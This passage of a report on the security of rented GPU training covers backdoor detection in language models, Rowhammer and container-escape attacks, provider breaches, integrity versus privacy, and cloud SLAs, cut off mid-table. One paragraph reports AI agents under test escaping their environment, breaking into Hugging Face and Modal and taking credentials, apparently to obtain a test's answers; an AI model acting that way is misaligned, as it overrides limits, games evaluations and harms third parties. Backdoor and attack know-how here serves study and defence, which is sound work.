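Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. It relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise some of their training text. The scanner lets the model write without a prompt, looks for strings that recur in the output and ranks them as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models backdoored to write insecure code. It can miss triggers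 that depend on context.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor.

*ToxScreen* (2026) tried candidate strings and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour, which recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. This method requires knowing what the bad behaviour is. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one, and instead produced strings that made the model misbehave for unrelated reasons. Some of the poisoned models also scored unusually on tests of truthfulness, which could give a customer a first hint of tampering.

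Another approach is to monitor the model while it runs and detect when a backdoor activates. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal signals. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that such probes ranked triggered cases above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time, even though the probes were not given the trigger. The researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and the probes may not work on other kinds of model or against an attacker who trains the backdoor to evade them.

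A customer who rents machines for a long job can also look for evidence of tampering in the checkpoints. The POTS method trains successive checkpoints briefly on clean data and looks for unusual changes in the weights. *BackFlush* (2026) criticises POTS for treating poisoning early in training as normal and for missing backdoors inserted after the initial training.

There may also be no separate backdoor component to find. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models with up to 24 billion weights in which a trigger planted during training made the model switch languages. They identified the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in choosing the output language in normal use. Depending on the model, the two lists shared about three to six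 heads, so the backdoor had reused parts that the model needed anyway.

Finding the parts of a model that respond to a trigger doesn't necessarily make it possible to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which also studied language-switching backdoors, found many internal features that responded reliably to the trigger, though turning them off rarely stopped the switch. But turning off certain features in the running state passed between layers could suppress it. The researchers knew the trigger from the start, which a customer would not.

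### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Another tenant may also be able to alter a model without the provider's help. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in cells arranged in rows. Rapidly reading one row many thousands of times drains charge from neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits. Security researchers call this Rowhammer, and have known for over a decade that it affects the memory of ordinary processors.

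In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's RTX A6000. They produced only eight bit flips in the four sections of memory they tested, but one flip in the wrong place can ruin a model. The damage depends on the number format. In the 16-bit format, flipping the highest bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies a small weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. One such flip cut the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet50 from 80.26% to 0.08%, and four other classifiers also fell below 1%. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect.

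The attack required the attacker and the victim to take turns on the same GPU, with data in the same section of its memory and error correction turned off. Nvidia's feature for dividing a GPU's memory between tenants prevents the overlap, as does renting the whole GPU. Customers with large training jobs usually rent whole machines, so this version of the attack mainly concerns smaller customers who share a GPU. The experiment used finished models, not training jobs. A drop from 80% to 0.08% would be easy to notice, although earlier attacks on ordinary processors have also planted backdoors with bit flips.

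Attacks published in 2026 are more dangerous because they change the GPU's page tables, which record what memory each program may use. In *GPUBreach* (2026), a program altered these tables to gain access to other programs' data on the GPU and then to the host computer's memory. The researchers used this access to tamper with models, steal cryptographic keys and gain administrator control. They demonstrated the complete attack on one GPU.

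In 2025, Nvidia advised switching on error-correcting memory, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. On the A6000, this takes about 6% of the memory and slows machine learning programs by 3% to 10%. Error correction can repair one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two, but a block with three may pass as correct data.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defeated error correction by producing far more bit flips. The same researchers' earlier attack, GPUHammer, produced about 16 per gigabyte. GPUThor produced between 72,000 and 377,000 on four workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. On an A6000 with error correction on, an ordinary program gained administrator control of the computer. Finding suitable flips took four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes. Even without a takeover, the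 attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, which made the card unusable until a reset.

Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the other cards they tested, including data-centre models such as the A10, L40 and A30. The earlier GPUHammer tests also found none on the A100, which is widely used for training. The known attacks therefore don't work on the cards that large training jobs normally use, but those cards may still be vulnerable to attack patterns that better suit their memory.

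Nvidia issued new guidance on 21 August 2026, and the researchers planned to publish their attack code on 15 November, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. Nvidia recommends combining error correction with an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, according to a summary by OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers. It also recommends monitoring memory errors and using data-centre cards where security matters more. In the GPUThor tests, an IOMMU blocked the takeover that relied on detected errors, but not the one that relied on an undetected error.

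Customers can't always follow this advice. Lin and colleagues rented their A4000, A4500 and A5000 cards from a cloud provider that offered no option to turn on error correction.

### Motive and opportunity

A large provider has strong commercial reasons not to tamper with a customer's job. Anthropic alone has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to renting computing capacity, and a provider caught sabotaging models could lose contracts on that scale. It would gain far less by skipping part of a job or planting a backdoor.

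The evidence that tampering is possible comes from experiments and proofs, not from any case of a real provider altering a customer's training. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, noted that nobody had reported a bit-flip attack in the wild. Google paid the GPUBreach researchers a $600 reward, while serious flaws in its Chrome browser can earn $43,000, according to heise online's *GPUBreach*. The difference suggests that Google did not consider the danger very great.

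The lack of known incidents is weaker evidence that backdoors are rare than it would be for most crimes, because a good backdoor gives no sign until somebody uses it. Even then, the victim may think the model made a mistake. A provider's fear for its reputation is a weaker deterrent when discovery is unlikely, and Goldwasser and colleagues' work implies that a customer who checks only the finished model can be very unlikely to discover a backdoor. Shortcuts are easier to deny than backdoors, since the provider can blame a disappointing model on the customer's data or settings. Reputation also restrains a new provider with few customers less than it restrains Amazon or Google.

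It does even less to restrain individuals. If an employee of the bank's provider sold loan approvals, the employee would keep the money and the provider would suffer the scandal. An outside intruder has no reputation with the customer to lose. Neither needs to control the GPUs, because anyone who can change the stored files can poison the training data. In the digit experiments, poisoning a tenth of the examples was enough.

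An attacker with access to the checkpoint storage could also replace the latest checkpoint before a restart. A job as large as Meta's Llama 3 run may give an attacker several such chances a day.

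## Who could read the data, code and weights

Anyone who can replace a checkpoint can usually copy it too, and copying is harder to notice because it doesn't change the job. During training, the customer's data, code and weights pass through many parts of the provider's system, and ordinary encryption keeps them unreadable in only some of those parts.

### From upload to disposal

| Stage | What is there | What ordinary encryption does | Who could still read it |
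|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Data and code | Protects them on the way across the internet | The provider's systems that receive them |
| Storage | Data, code, finished weights | Protects against theft of the disks | Any account with permission to read the files; the provider, if it holds the keys |
| Main memory | Batches of data, running code, passwords | Usually nothing | Anyone who controls the operating system or hypervisor |
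| GPU memory | Current batch, weights, gradients | Usually nothing | Anyone who controls the server; another tenant on the same GPU, if isolation fails |
| Network between servers | Gradients, intermediate results | Varies by provider, often nothing | Whoever runs the network; other tenants, if isolation fails |
| Checkpoints | All the weights and the training state | Same as storage | Same as storage |
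| Logs and monitoring | Job names, GPU activity, error messages | Same as storage | Support staff; anyone with access to the dashboard |
| Disposal | Remains on disks, in memory and in devices | Makes old disks unreadable if the provider destroys the key | The next tenant, if the provider doesn't clean the machine |

With encryption at rest, the storage system scrambles each file with a secret key before writing it to disk and unscrambles it whenever an authorised account requests it. This protects against somebody who steals a disk or buys a discarded one, but not against somebody who logs in with an authorised account. Encryption in transit scrambles data as it travels between two computers, but the computer at each end can read it.

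Whoever holds the key can still read encrypted files. Fireworks AI, which hosts AI models for other businesses, encrypts all the models and datasets it stores. According to its *Data security*, it offers neither customer-controlled keys nor a way to encrypt files before uploading them, so the company can decrypt everything. A customer who rents bare servers can encrypt its files before uploading them and keep the key. But the training program needs the key to read the files, so the key must be in the rented machine's memory at that point.

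Logs can reveal information about a customer even if nobody opens its files. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests that SemiAnalysis ran between April and July 2026 on 32 clusters from 25 GPU providers. (Neoclouds are newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs.) One provider gave the testers a monitoring dashboard that also showed another tenant's machine. The dashboard relied on a single access key that could retrieve the records of every tenant, including banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency. The records covered GPU activity, storage use and project names, so they revealed what the tenants were doing but not their data or weights. A customer's own logs can reveal more if its program prints data samples or passwords when it fails.

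At the end of a rental, the provider should wipe the server before the next tenant arrives. Nanos and colleagues found providers that passed machines on without rebuilding them from scratch. Wiping the disk isn't always enough, because many GPU servers contain Nvidia's BlueField network card, which has its own processor and operating system. Providers use the card to keep tenants' traffic apart. By default, a tenant with administrator rights on the server can install software on the card, and that software remains after the provider wipes the server. The next tenant's network traffic would then pass through the altered card. The testers found at least one server where this was possible.

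### Why a GPU needs readable numbers

Training depends on relationships between numbers that encryption destroys. Suppose a toy scheme encrypts each number by adding a secret 7. To multiply a weight of 3 by an input of 4, a GPU would multiply the encrypted values, 10 and 11, and get 110. Subtracting the secret 7 gives 103 instead of 12. Real encryption scrambles numbers far more thoroughly. Special encryption schemes and processors can get around this problem but have drawbacks. Ordinary training uses neither, so the server decrypts everything before the GPU starts work.

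If a hospital trains a model on patient notes, the notes are in main memory as plain text. The training program converts the words to numbers before sending them to the GPU, but this is not encryption. Anyone with the list that matches words to numbers, which is often public, can convert them back.

Weights are harder to collect from GPU memory than from a checkpoint, because an attacker on one server would get only a fragment of a large model. A checkpoint puts all the fragments in storage, where a single account may be able to read the whole model.

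### The provider's staff

What employees can read depends on how the provider sets up its systems. Whoever controls a hypervisor can normally read the memory of the virtual machines on it, although AWS says its current server design gives its operators no way to do so. On bare-metal servers, the provider may keep its own login for maintenance. On one cluster that Nanos and colleagues tested, a single provider key gave full administrator access to every server. An employee with that key could have read any file on those servers and copied their memory.

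The leading AI developers usually rent whole bare-metal clusters and give the provider's operators read-only access, according to Nanos and colleagues. Read-only access stops the operators from changing a job, but they may still see parts of it, depending on what the access covers.

Other providers rely on restricting and recording access. Fireworks AI states that only a minimal group of its employees can reach its production systems, and that it logs all access and reviews it periodically. Logs can help identify a dishonest employee afterwards, but the customer usually depends on the provider to read them. Logs are also less useful when an outsider has an employee's credentials, because the activity may look like normal work.

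### Other tenants: flaws that researchers demonstrated

Providers often separate tenants on a shared server with containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs and limits what the program can see of the rest of the machine. Unlike a virtual machine, a container shares the host's operating system, so a single flaw in the software that manages containers can let a program escape its container.

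Wiz, a cloud security company, found such a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, the software that connects containers to GPUs, and describes it in *NVIDIAScape*. When a container started, the toolkit ran a helper program with administrator rights on the host. The helper inherited settings from the container, including one that makes a program load an extra file of code before anything else. An attacker could put a malicious file in the container and point this setting to it, and the helper would run the file with full control of the host. The attack needed only a three-line container definition.

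On a server shared by several tenants, the attacker could have read, stolen or altered all of their data and models. Wiz demonstrated the flaw on a test machine by writing a harmless file outside the container. It reported the flaw in May 2025, and Nvidia published a fix on 15 July, two days before Wiz released the details. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known exploitation in an assessment dated 18 July, which is included in MITRE's public vulnerability record. CISA made that assessment only a day after Wiz released the details, so it is little evidence of what attackers did later.

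The fix protected only the machines that had it installed, and a year later Nanos and colleagues used the same flaw to break out of containers at multiple providers. Those containers ran inside virtual machines, so the testers gained control of the virtual machines but not the physical servers. They didn't try to break out of the virtual machines. A customer who rents whole servers doesn't share them with other customers, but can still lose control of a server by running a container that somebody else built.

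Wiz had demonstrated similar weaknesses earlier. Over about a year, its researchers uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, three services that store or run customers' models, and broke out of the containers. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) quotes one of them, Hillai Ben-Sasson, saying they accessed "millions of confidential AI artifacts like models, data sets, code". The companies fixed the weaknesses after Wiz reported them.

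Nanos and colleagues found a worse combination at one GPU provider, where tenants shared the system that assigns programs to servers and the cluster's software was more than two years out of date. The testers identified three possible ways to run commands inside another tenant's environment. They built one in an afternoon and tried it on a second account of their own. A company that runs AI models for the public was a tenant on the same equipment, so the flaw also put that company's users at risk.

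The network between servers can also fail to keep tenants apart. Many training clusters use a fast network called InfiniBand, which separates tenants with partition keys. These are numbers that determine which machines can see each other, and they don't encrypt anything. On one cluster, the provider had given the testers a new partition but left the default one active. The testers could see 532 machine names and other network endpoints, some belonging to other customers, and went no further. Seeing a machine's name is much less serious than reading its gradients, but it meant that the separation between tenants had failed.

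### Leftover GPU memory

GPUs have a small, fast area called local memory, where programs keep the numbers they are working on. In 2023, the security company Trail of Bits found that some GPUs did not clear this memory between programs. The company's *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes how one user could read what another had left there, using an attack program of fewer than ten lines.

In a test on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT running a language model with 7 billion weights, the attacker could collect about 5.5 megabytes at a time, adding up to about 181 megabytes for each question the victim asked. This was enough to reconstruct the model's answers with only a few mistakes.

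The attack worked because the model's last calculation before choosing a word multiplies about 128 megabytes of weights by a list of numbers that takes up only 4 kilobytes. The attacker could steal the whole list but not all the weights. However, the victim was using a public model, so the attacker could identify it from about 80 megabytes of weight fragments that leaked from earlier calculations, then download the rest of the weights.

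The same method would work much less well against a private model in training. The attacker would have no public copy to download, and because the weights change at every step, fragments collected at different times would come from slightly different versions of the model. Private data is more exposed than the weights, because even a few megabytes can contain something sensitive.

Trail of Bits found the flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and Google confirmed it in some from Imagination. CERT/CC, the US centre that coordinated the disclosure, said the tests had not found it on Nvidia devices, which most training jobs use. Earlier research had found comparable leaks on Nvidia GPUs, which may be why Nvidia had already dealt with the problem. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, the company created a mode that stops programs from using the GPU at the same time and clears the GPU's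 registers, which are small storage areas, between programs.

### Outside intruders: thefts that happened

Fireworks AI discovered on 6 October 2026 that an intruder was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the intruder read the environment variables of jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. These variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and customers had stored passwords and access keys in them. Fireworks initially said it had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models, datasets or training data.

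On 9 November the company corrected this, saying its investigators had found an impact on "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). "Incomplete models" could mean partial copies, or models whose training had not finished. Fireworks said payment card numbers were not affected. It had encrypted its stored models and datasets, but a storage system decrypts files for any account that has permission to read them.

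A second theft came through a cloud provider that Fireworks rented from, which hosted its research and development machines. Intruders attacked the provider on 23 October and used it the next day to reach those machines and run their own program, as Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. They gained access to datasets, invoices and other company data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose report Claims Journal carried, that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data.

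Several of Fireworks' customers then reported losses of their own:

- Uber said an attacker had used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data from a cloud environment that Uber had built for the company. Uber's alerts never went off. Figures for three US states in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* add up to 7,870 people.
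- Notion, which makes workplace software, lost chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces, according to Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*. Fireworks told Notion on 6 November that intruders might have reached customer data, a month after discovering the first intrusion.
- Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its AI coding agents. The records contained further credentials, which led to a tampered extension appearing in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours.

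David cautions that none of the companies has confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three losses.

Fireworks linked the attack to a criminal group that sells stolen access to AI models. Researchers at Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant have investigated several such cases, which they call "LLMjacking". The criminals run models at the victim's expense and resell the access. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports losses of more than $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total. The attackers usually got in with a stolen cloud credential, then looked for more credentials. In one case they also searched the victim's databases for passwords and performed storage operations linked to data theft. Attackers who mainly want computing power can therefore also take a customer's data.

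In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. They first made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal its environment variables, and later gained administrator rights over several clusters. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence that they tampered with public models. When it published the notice, it was still checking whether customer data was affected.

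The agents also ran code at Modal, a cloud computing company, as Fortune (2026) reports. The weak point was a service that one of Modal's customers had left open to the internet without a password, while Modal's own isolation held.

### Governments and rival providers

How much a government can obtain with a legal order depends on what the provider can read. If the customer has encrypted its stored files and kept the only key, the provider can hand over only the encrypted files. During training, though, the key and the data are both on the provider's machines.

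A provider that sells competing AI models, as the big cloud companies do, also has a commercial reason to read a customer's files. It might learn more from the training code and settings than from the weights, because the code and settings show how the customer got its results.

The provider can learn about a training run without opening any files. Its billing records show how many GPU-hours the customer used, which is a fair guide to the scale of the model. For example, 10,000 GPUs used for 90 days come to 21.6 million GPU-hours. Power use and network traffic may also show when the job was running well and when it stopped.

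The thefts of 2026 are not evidence that any provider has copied a customer's model for its own use. But fear for its reputation deters a provider less from copying than from tampering, because copying a checkpoint leaves no fault in the original for the customer to notice.

### Large clouds and small ones

Nanos and colleagues ran the most detailed independent comparison of security at GPU providers. Microsoft's Azure passed four checks for outdated software that an unnamed smaller provider failed completely. SemiAnalysis rates the smaller provider "Bronze", which its *GPU Cloud Reviews* defines as meeting the minimum criteria, and gives Azure the higher "Gold" rating. However, Azure's Nvidia driver was older than the recommended minimum in the environments where the testers checked it.

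Large clouds also do more to find flaws before attackers can use them. Azure and Google Cloud pay outsiders who report serious flaws, with top rewards in the six figures. Nanos and colleagues knew of only one specialist GPU provider, Together, with a paid programme. Most of the specialists they tested updated their software on a fixed cycle of a month or longer, which gives attackers time to use a published flaw.

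The evidence for the gap has limits. The comparison with Azure covers only software versions, and the testers did not name the providers with the worst isolation failures. Providers supplied the clusters and knew who was testing them, so ordinary customers may get worse clusters. SemiAnalysis sells research to the industry, although *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) states that no client's payments depend on the ratings.

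Even a large provider can expose one customer's data to another without an attack. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025), the company found in September 2025 that a fault in its service for running AI models had sent a limited number of responses from certain third-party models to the wrong recipients.

### Why weights are a special target

The training data for a large language model can take up tens of terabytes, and much of it often comes from public web pages. A thief who steals only the data still has to pay to train a model on it. Anyone who has the weights avoids that expense and, with enough GPUs, can run the model without the original data or training code, or train it further for other purposes.

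The weights are also small for their value. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. That fits on one disk and can be copied in about 11 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. A thief can skip the other six-sevenths of the 5.6-terabyte checkpoint, which is needed only to resume training in the same state. A checkpoint from late in the job may be nearly as useful as the finished model.

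A customer can change a stolen password but can't stop a thief from using stolen weights or private data, such as medical records. When medical records are stolen, the harm falls on the people in them. A thief can profit from a few thousand records, whereas a small fragment of a model's weights is almost worthless.

A limit on outgoing traffic is a useful defence for weights. At 10 megabits per second, copying 800 gigabytes would take more than seven days, which gives the customer time to notice. But training jobs routinely write large checkpoints to storage, so the limit has to cover that storage too. On a rented cluster, the provider runs the storage and the network, so a customer's limit can't stop the provider from copying the weights.

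## How integrity and privacy differ, and why one does not secure the other

Protecting integrity does not guarantee privacy, because a provider can train a model exactly as ordered and still secretly copy its weights. Some ways of checking integrity also make privacy worse. A provider that never looks at the customer's data may still return a wrong model, so privacy does not guarantee integrity either.

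### Each can fail while the other holds

Suppose an employee of the provider copies a hospital's patient notes while the hospital's training job runs. Every calculation is still right, and the weights match those of an honest run. An auditor who recomputed the whole job would find no errors, even though the employee now has the notes.

A traffic-sign model trained on public photographs needs integrity but not privacy. Anyone may look at the photographs, but nobody should be able to make the model misread a stop sign. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues use this example to explain why their checking system, GOAT, protects only integrity. The customer uploads encrypted data, which a trusted execution environment decrypts and passes to the GPU in plain text. The environment then checks the GPU's work by recomputing randomly chosen steps. Because the GPU's copy is unencrypted, the provider could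 read the whole dataset and still pass every check.

Another tenant can also damage integrity without learning anything. Lin and colleagues ruined image classifiers by flipping bits in the victim's weights, without needing to read them.

Encrypting the data throughout the job does not guarantee a correct result. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and only the customer can decrypt the answer. Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023) explain in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that the provider can still run a different calculation from the one the customer requested. If the customer sends encrypted versions of 3 and 4 and asks for their product, the provider can add them instead. The customer decrypts the result and gets 7 instead of 12, even though the provider never learns any of the numbers.

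Repeating the request with a new key may not expose the switch. *Verifiable Computing Using Computation Fingerprints Within FHE* (2021) proves that a server can keep a table of wrong answers and return the same wrong answer each time a request is repeated, encrypted under the customer's current key, without ever having that key.

### Four differences

| | Integrity failure | Privacy failure |
|---|---|---|
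| Can the customer see it in the finished model? | Sometimes, but rarely with a backdoor | Almost never, because copying changes nothing |
| Can the customer undo it? | Usually, by retraining from a clean checkpoint | No, except by replacing stolen passwords and keys |
| Does repeating the job elsewhere help? | Yes, if honest runs give comparable results | No, it exposes the data to another party |
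| Who gains from it? | A provider saving money, or a saboteur | Rivals, criminals, governments, dishonest employees |

A customer who keeps records can detect crude tampering. *AI Integrity* (2026), which examines backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI models, gives the example of an attacker who adds random noise to the weights, which makes the loss rise sharply. A developer who has logged the loss at every checkpoint can see the jump. A more careful attacker can avoid causing one. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) nudged a training job's gradients in a chosen direction and changed the model's answers to targeted inputs, while its overall benchmark scores barely moved. Any evidence of a theft would be in logs rather than in the model.

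Retraining can give the customer the model it ordered, but repeating a job of 21.6 million GPU-hours would cost about $43 million at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. It also can't reverse harm that the bad model has already done, such as approving fraudulent loans. Retraining can't undo a data leak either, because nobody can recall a copied dataset. Stolen weights lose value as better models appear, but a patient's diagnosis may stay sensitive for life.

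The motives differ too. A lazy provider wants to save computing time, which copying data does not do, but a provider that builds its own models may want a customer's information. A January 2025 staff report from the FTC, the US competition regulator, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It found that at least one cloud provider saw its partnership as a "bridge" to learning how to develop frontier models, the most advanced ones, and that several of the agreements gave the provider access to its partner's core technology. The AI developers agreed to this, so it isn't evidence of spying, but it shows that providers want the information.

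### Why checking the work can expose it

The obvious way to check a provider is to give the same job to another one. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this and guarantees the correct result if at least one provider is honest. When the results differ, a referee finds the first operation on which the providers disagree and recomputes only that operation. The total computation at least doubles. Every provider needs the training data and starting weights, as does the referee unless the customer takes that role.

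Suppose each provider has a 1% chance of tampering with a job and, separately, a 1% chance of leaking its data. If a customer runs the same job on two independent providers and compares the resulting models, tampering goes unnoticed only if both return the same wrong model, which happens at most 0.01% of the time. But the chance that at least one provider leaks the data rises from 1% to 1.99%.

Comparing results also requires honest providers to get the same numbers, which is harder when their GPUs come from different manufacturers, because the chips round intermediate results differently. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) solved this for training in a 4-bit number format by making every sum exact. Training a model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps gave identical results on AMD and Nvidia GPUs, so a customer could compare results from two providers that use different chips.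 In tests of three models on AMD GPUs with the larger inputs, exact sums made each step take 11.8% to 60.5% longer.

An auditor who checks only a sample of steps needs much less computing power but still needs the training data. In OVIG, a committee reruns random stretches of the job and compares the gradients, which adds 14.3% to the computation. The customer has to publish the dataset, starting weights and settings beforehand. Su and colleagues say that OVIG does not keep data private during disputes.

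In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) released a language model with 1.6 billion weights, together with all its pretraining data, its code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can rerun any step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same numbers, so an auditor could catch a trainer who used undisclosed data at that step. Training took about five times as much computing as it would with standard software. The approach also gives up secrecy entirely, so a commercial developer that used it would be giving away its product.

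Some methods reduce the conflict, but they may protect only the provider's secrets. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a customer to check a provider's fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) without seeing the weights. The provider records intermediate results as it trains. The customer later picks parts of the job, and a trusted execution environment at the provider recomputes them and reports only whether they match the record. However, the provider still has the customer's training data.

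A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, has a similar limit. It can hide the data from an auditor, but the provider that computes the proof normally has to read the data. These proofs are also very slow. Arun and colleagues cite about 15 minutes for a single training step of a small network.

The customer can avoid adding another party by rechecking sampled steps on its own machine, but this is practical only if the model is small enough to run there.

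### Where the two overlap

An intruder with administrator rights on a training server can usually read the data in memory and change the gradients. Isolation between tenants and strict limits on staff access therefore protect both privacy and integrity. Theft can also lead to tampering, as when credentials stolen in the Fireworks breach led to the altered extension in Cursor's marketplace.

Tampering can also cause a leak. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) studied malicious training code that ran in a secure environment and could not communicate with the attacker who wrote it. The code hid training data in the model, and the attacker recovered the data after the customer released the model.

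One method wrote the data into the last bits of each weight, which have little effect on the model's answers. An attacker who used 16 bits in each of 10 million weights could store 20 megabytes in the model. This way, a text classifier leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents without losing accuracy. Another attack added artificial training examples whose labels encoded the secret data. The attacker then only needed to query the model on those examples to recover the labels. Song and colleagues reconstructed 17 complete face images from a model that only classified faces by gender.

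Homomorphic encryption has a similar weakness. A dishonest server can return an altered result that decrypts properly under some secret keys and fails under others, then watch how the customer reacts. Each reaction reveals something about the key, and with enough of them the server can recover it and read the data. Viand and colleagues report practical attacks of this kind on all the major schemes. The encryption therefore keeps data private from an honest-but-curious provider but might not protect it from a malicious one.

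### Is integrity cheaper to obtain?

Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) concluded in *SafetyNets* that integrity appears to be "a more practically achievable security goal than privacy". In their system, a server runs a neural network and produces a short proof that it did so correctly. For a batch of 4,096 handwritten digits, the customer's computer needed less than 10 seconds. With CryptoNets, which runs a similar network on encrypted inputs, it needed about 600 seconds, mostly for encryption. Ghodsi and colleagues called this a rough comparison because the systems have different goals. Both systems ran small, already trained networks with restricted types of calculation, so the result is only weak evidence about training.

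Integrity can be checked by sampling, but privacy has to be protected at every step. Recomputing a few dozen random steps is almost always enough to catch a provider that skips a tenth of the work. A provider that can read the GPUs' memory during 1% of the steps, however, can copy the weights during any one of them. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues likewise note that Slalom, a system for protecting finished models, has a privacy option that adds much more overhead than its correctness checks.

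The advantage shrinks against an attacker who changes only a few steps, because the alternatives to sampling, from running everything twice to computing a cryptographic proof of the whole job, require much more computation. OVIG also detects tampering only if it changes the gradients by more than normal hardware differences would.

Privacy can be easier to protect than integrity against some threats, such as disk theft, because encrypting stored files is routine. A trusted execution environment that includes the GPU can hide the data and protect the computation at the same time.

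The claim therefore holds better for a customer who wants to catch a provider cutting corners throughout the job than for one who fears a rare, deliberate change.

### Three customers

For a hospital training a model on patient notes, privacy matters more than integrity. Doctors can test the model before using it, and the hospital can retrain it if it is wrong, but nobody can withdraw a leaked diagnosis. The hospital should therefore avoid sending the notes to a second provider to check the training. If the model is small, the hospital can rerun some of the training steps on its own server instead.

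Integrity still affects patients' privacy. The hospital may use differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one person's record can influence the model, usually by adding random noise to the gradients. Patients must trust that the trainer added the noise. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that testing a training algorithm from the outside cannot confirm this. An algorithm could behave normally until a hidden trigger made it output the training data. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes that a trusted execution environment recompute random steps and issue a certificate. The certificate helps protect patients from people who use the model, but not from the provider, because in this design the dataset is in the GPU's memory.

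A maker of driver-assistance systems that trains on public road images can put integrity first. Ordinary test drives won't reveal a backdoor like the one that made a model read a stop sign with a Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, and such a failure could kill someone. Because the images are already public, the company can send its job to two providers and let outside auditors replay it. If it later adds video from its customers' cars, which will show faces, number plates and the places people visit, it could then replicate only the part of the training that uses public images.

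The developer of a frontier language model needs both integrity and privacy. *AI Integrity* considers the most serious long-term threat to be a model that secretly works for an attacker in many situations without needing a trigger. It judged that models at the time lacked the abilities for this but might soon have them. Privacy matters because the developer's weights and methods are valuable to rivals and governments. According to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* in The Indian Express, some employees had argued that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily. In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

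Suppliers are also a risk. According to GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill*, Meta paused its work with Mercor, which supplies training data, after a security breach, and OpenAI and Anthropic checked whether their own data was exposed. Better security at the GPU provider would not prevent a breach at a supplier.

Running the whole job again at a second provider would double a very large bill and give another company the weights. The developer could instead rerun selected steps on a cluster it owns, if it has one large enough. Rerunning them on other machines at the same provider would catch faulty hardware, but a dishonest provider could alter both runs.

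## What service-level agreements promise

Customers who can't check a training job themselves may look to the contract for protection. Its most precise promises are in the service-level agreement (SLA), which sets a measurable level of service and the remedy if the provider misses it. For rented machines, that level is nearly always availability, usually the percentage of a month in which the machine had a working network connection. The largest clouds' published SLAs offer no compensation if a machine that stays connected produces wrong results or if a provider's employee copies a customer's data.

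### Uptime at the three largest clouds

AWS's *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement* (2022), which was still current in August 2026, sets a monthly uptime target of 99.5% for a single machine, but AWS commits only to "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach it. Microsoft (2025) and Google Cloud's *Compute Engine Service Level Agreement (SLA)* both set 99.9% for most single machines, though Microsoft's figure applies only to machines with its faster disks. In a 30-day month, 99.5% allows 3.6 hours of downtime and 99.9% allows 43 minutes.

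| | AWS | Microsoft (December 2025 edition) | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
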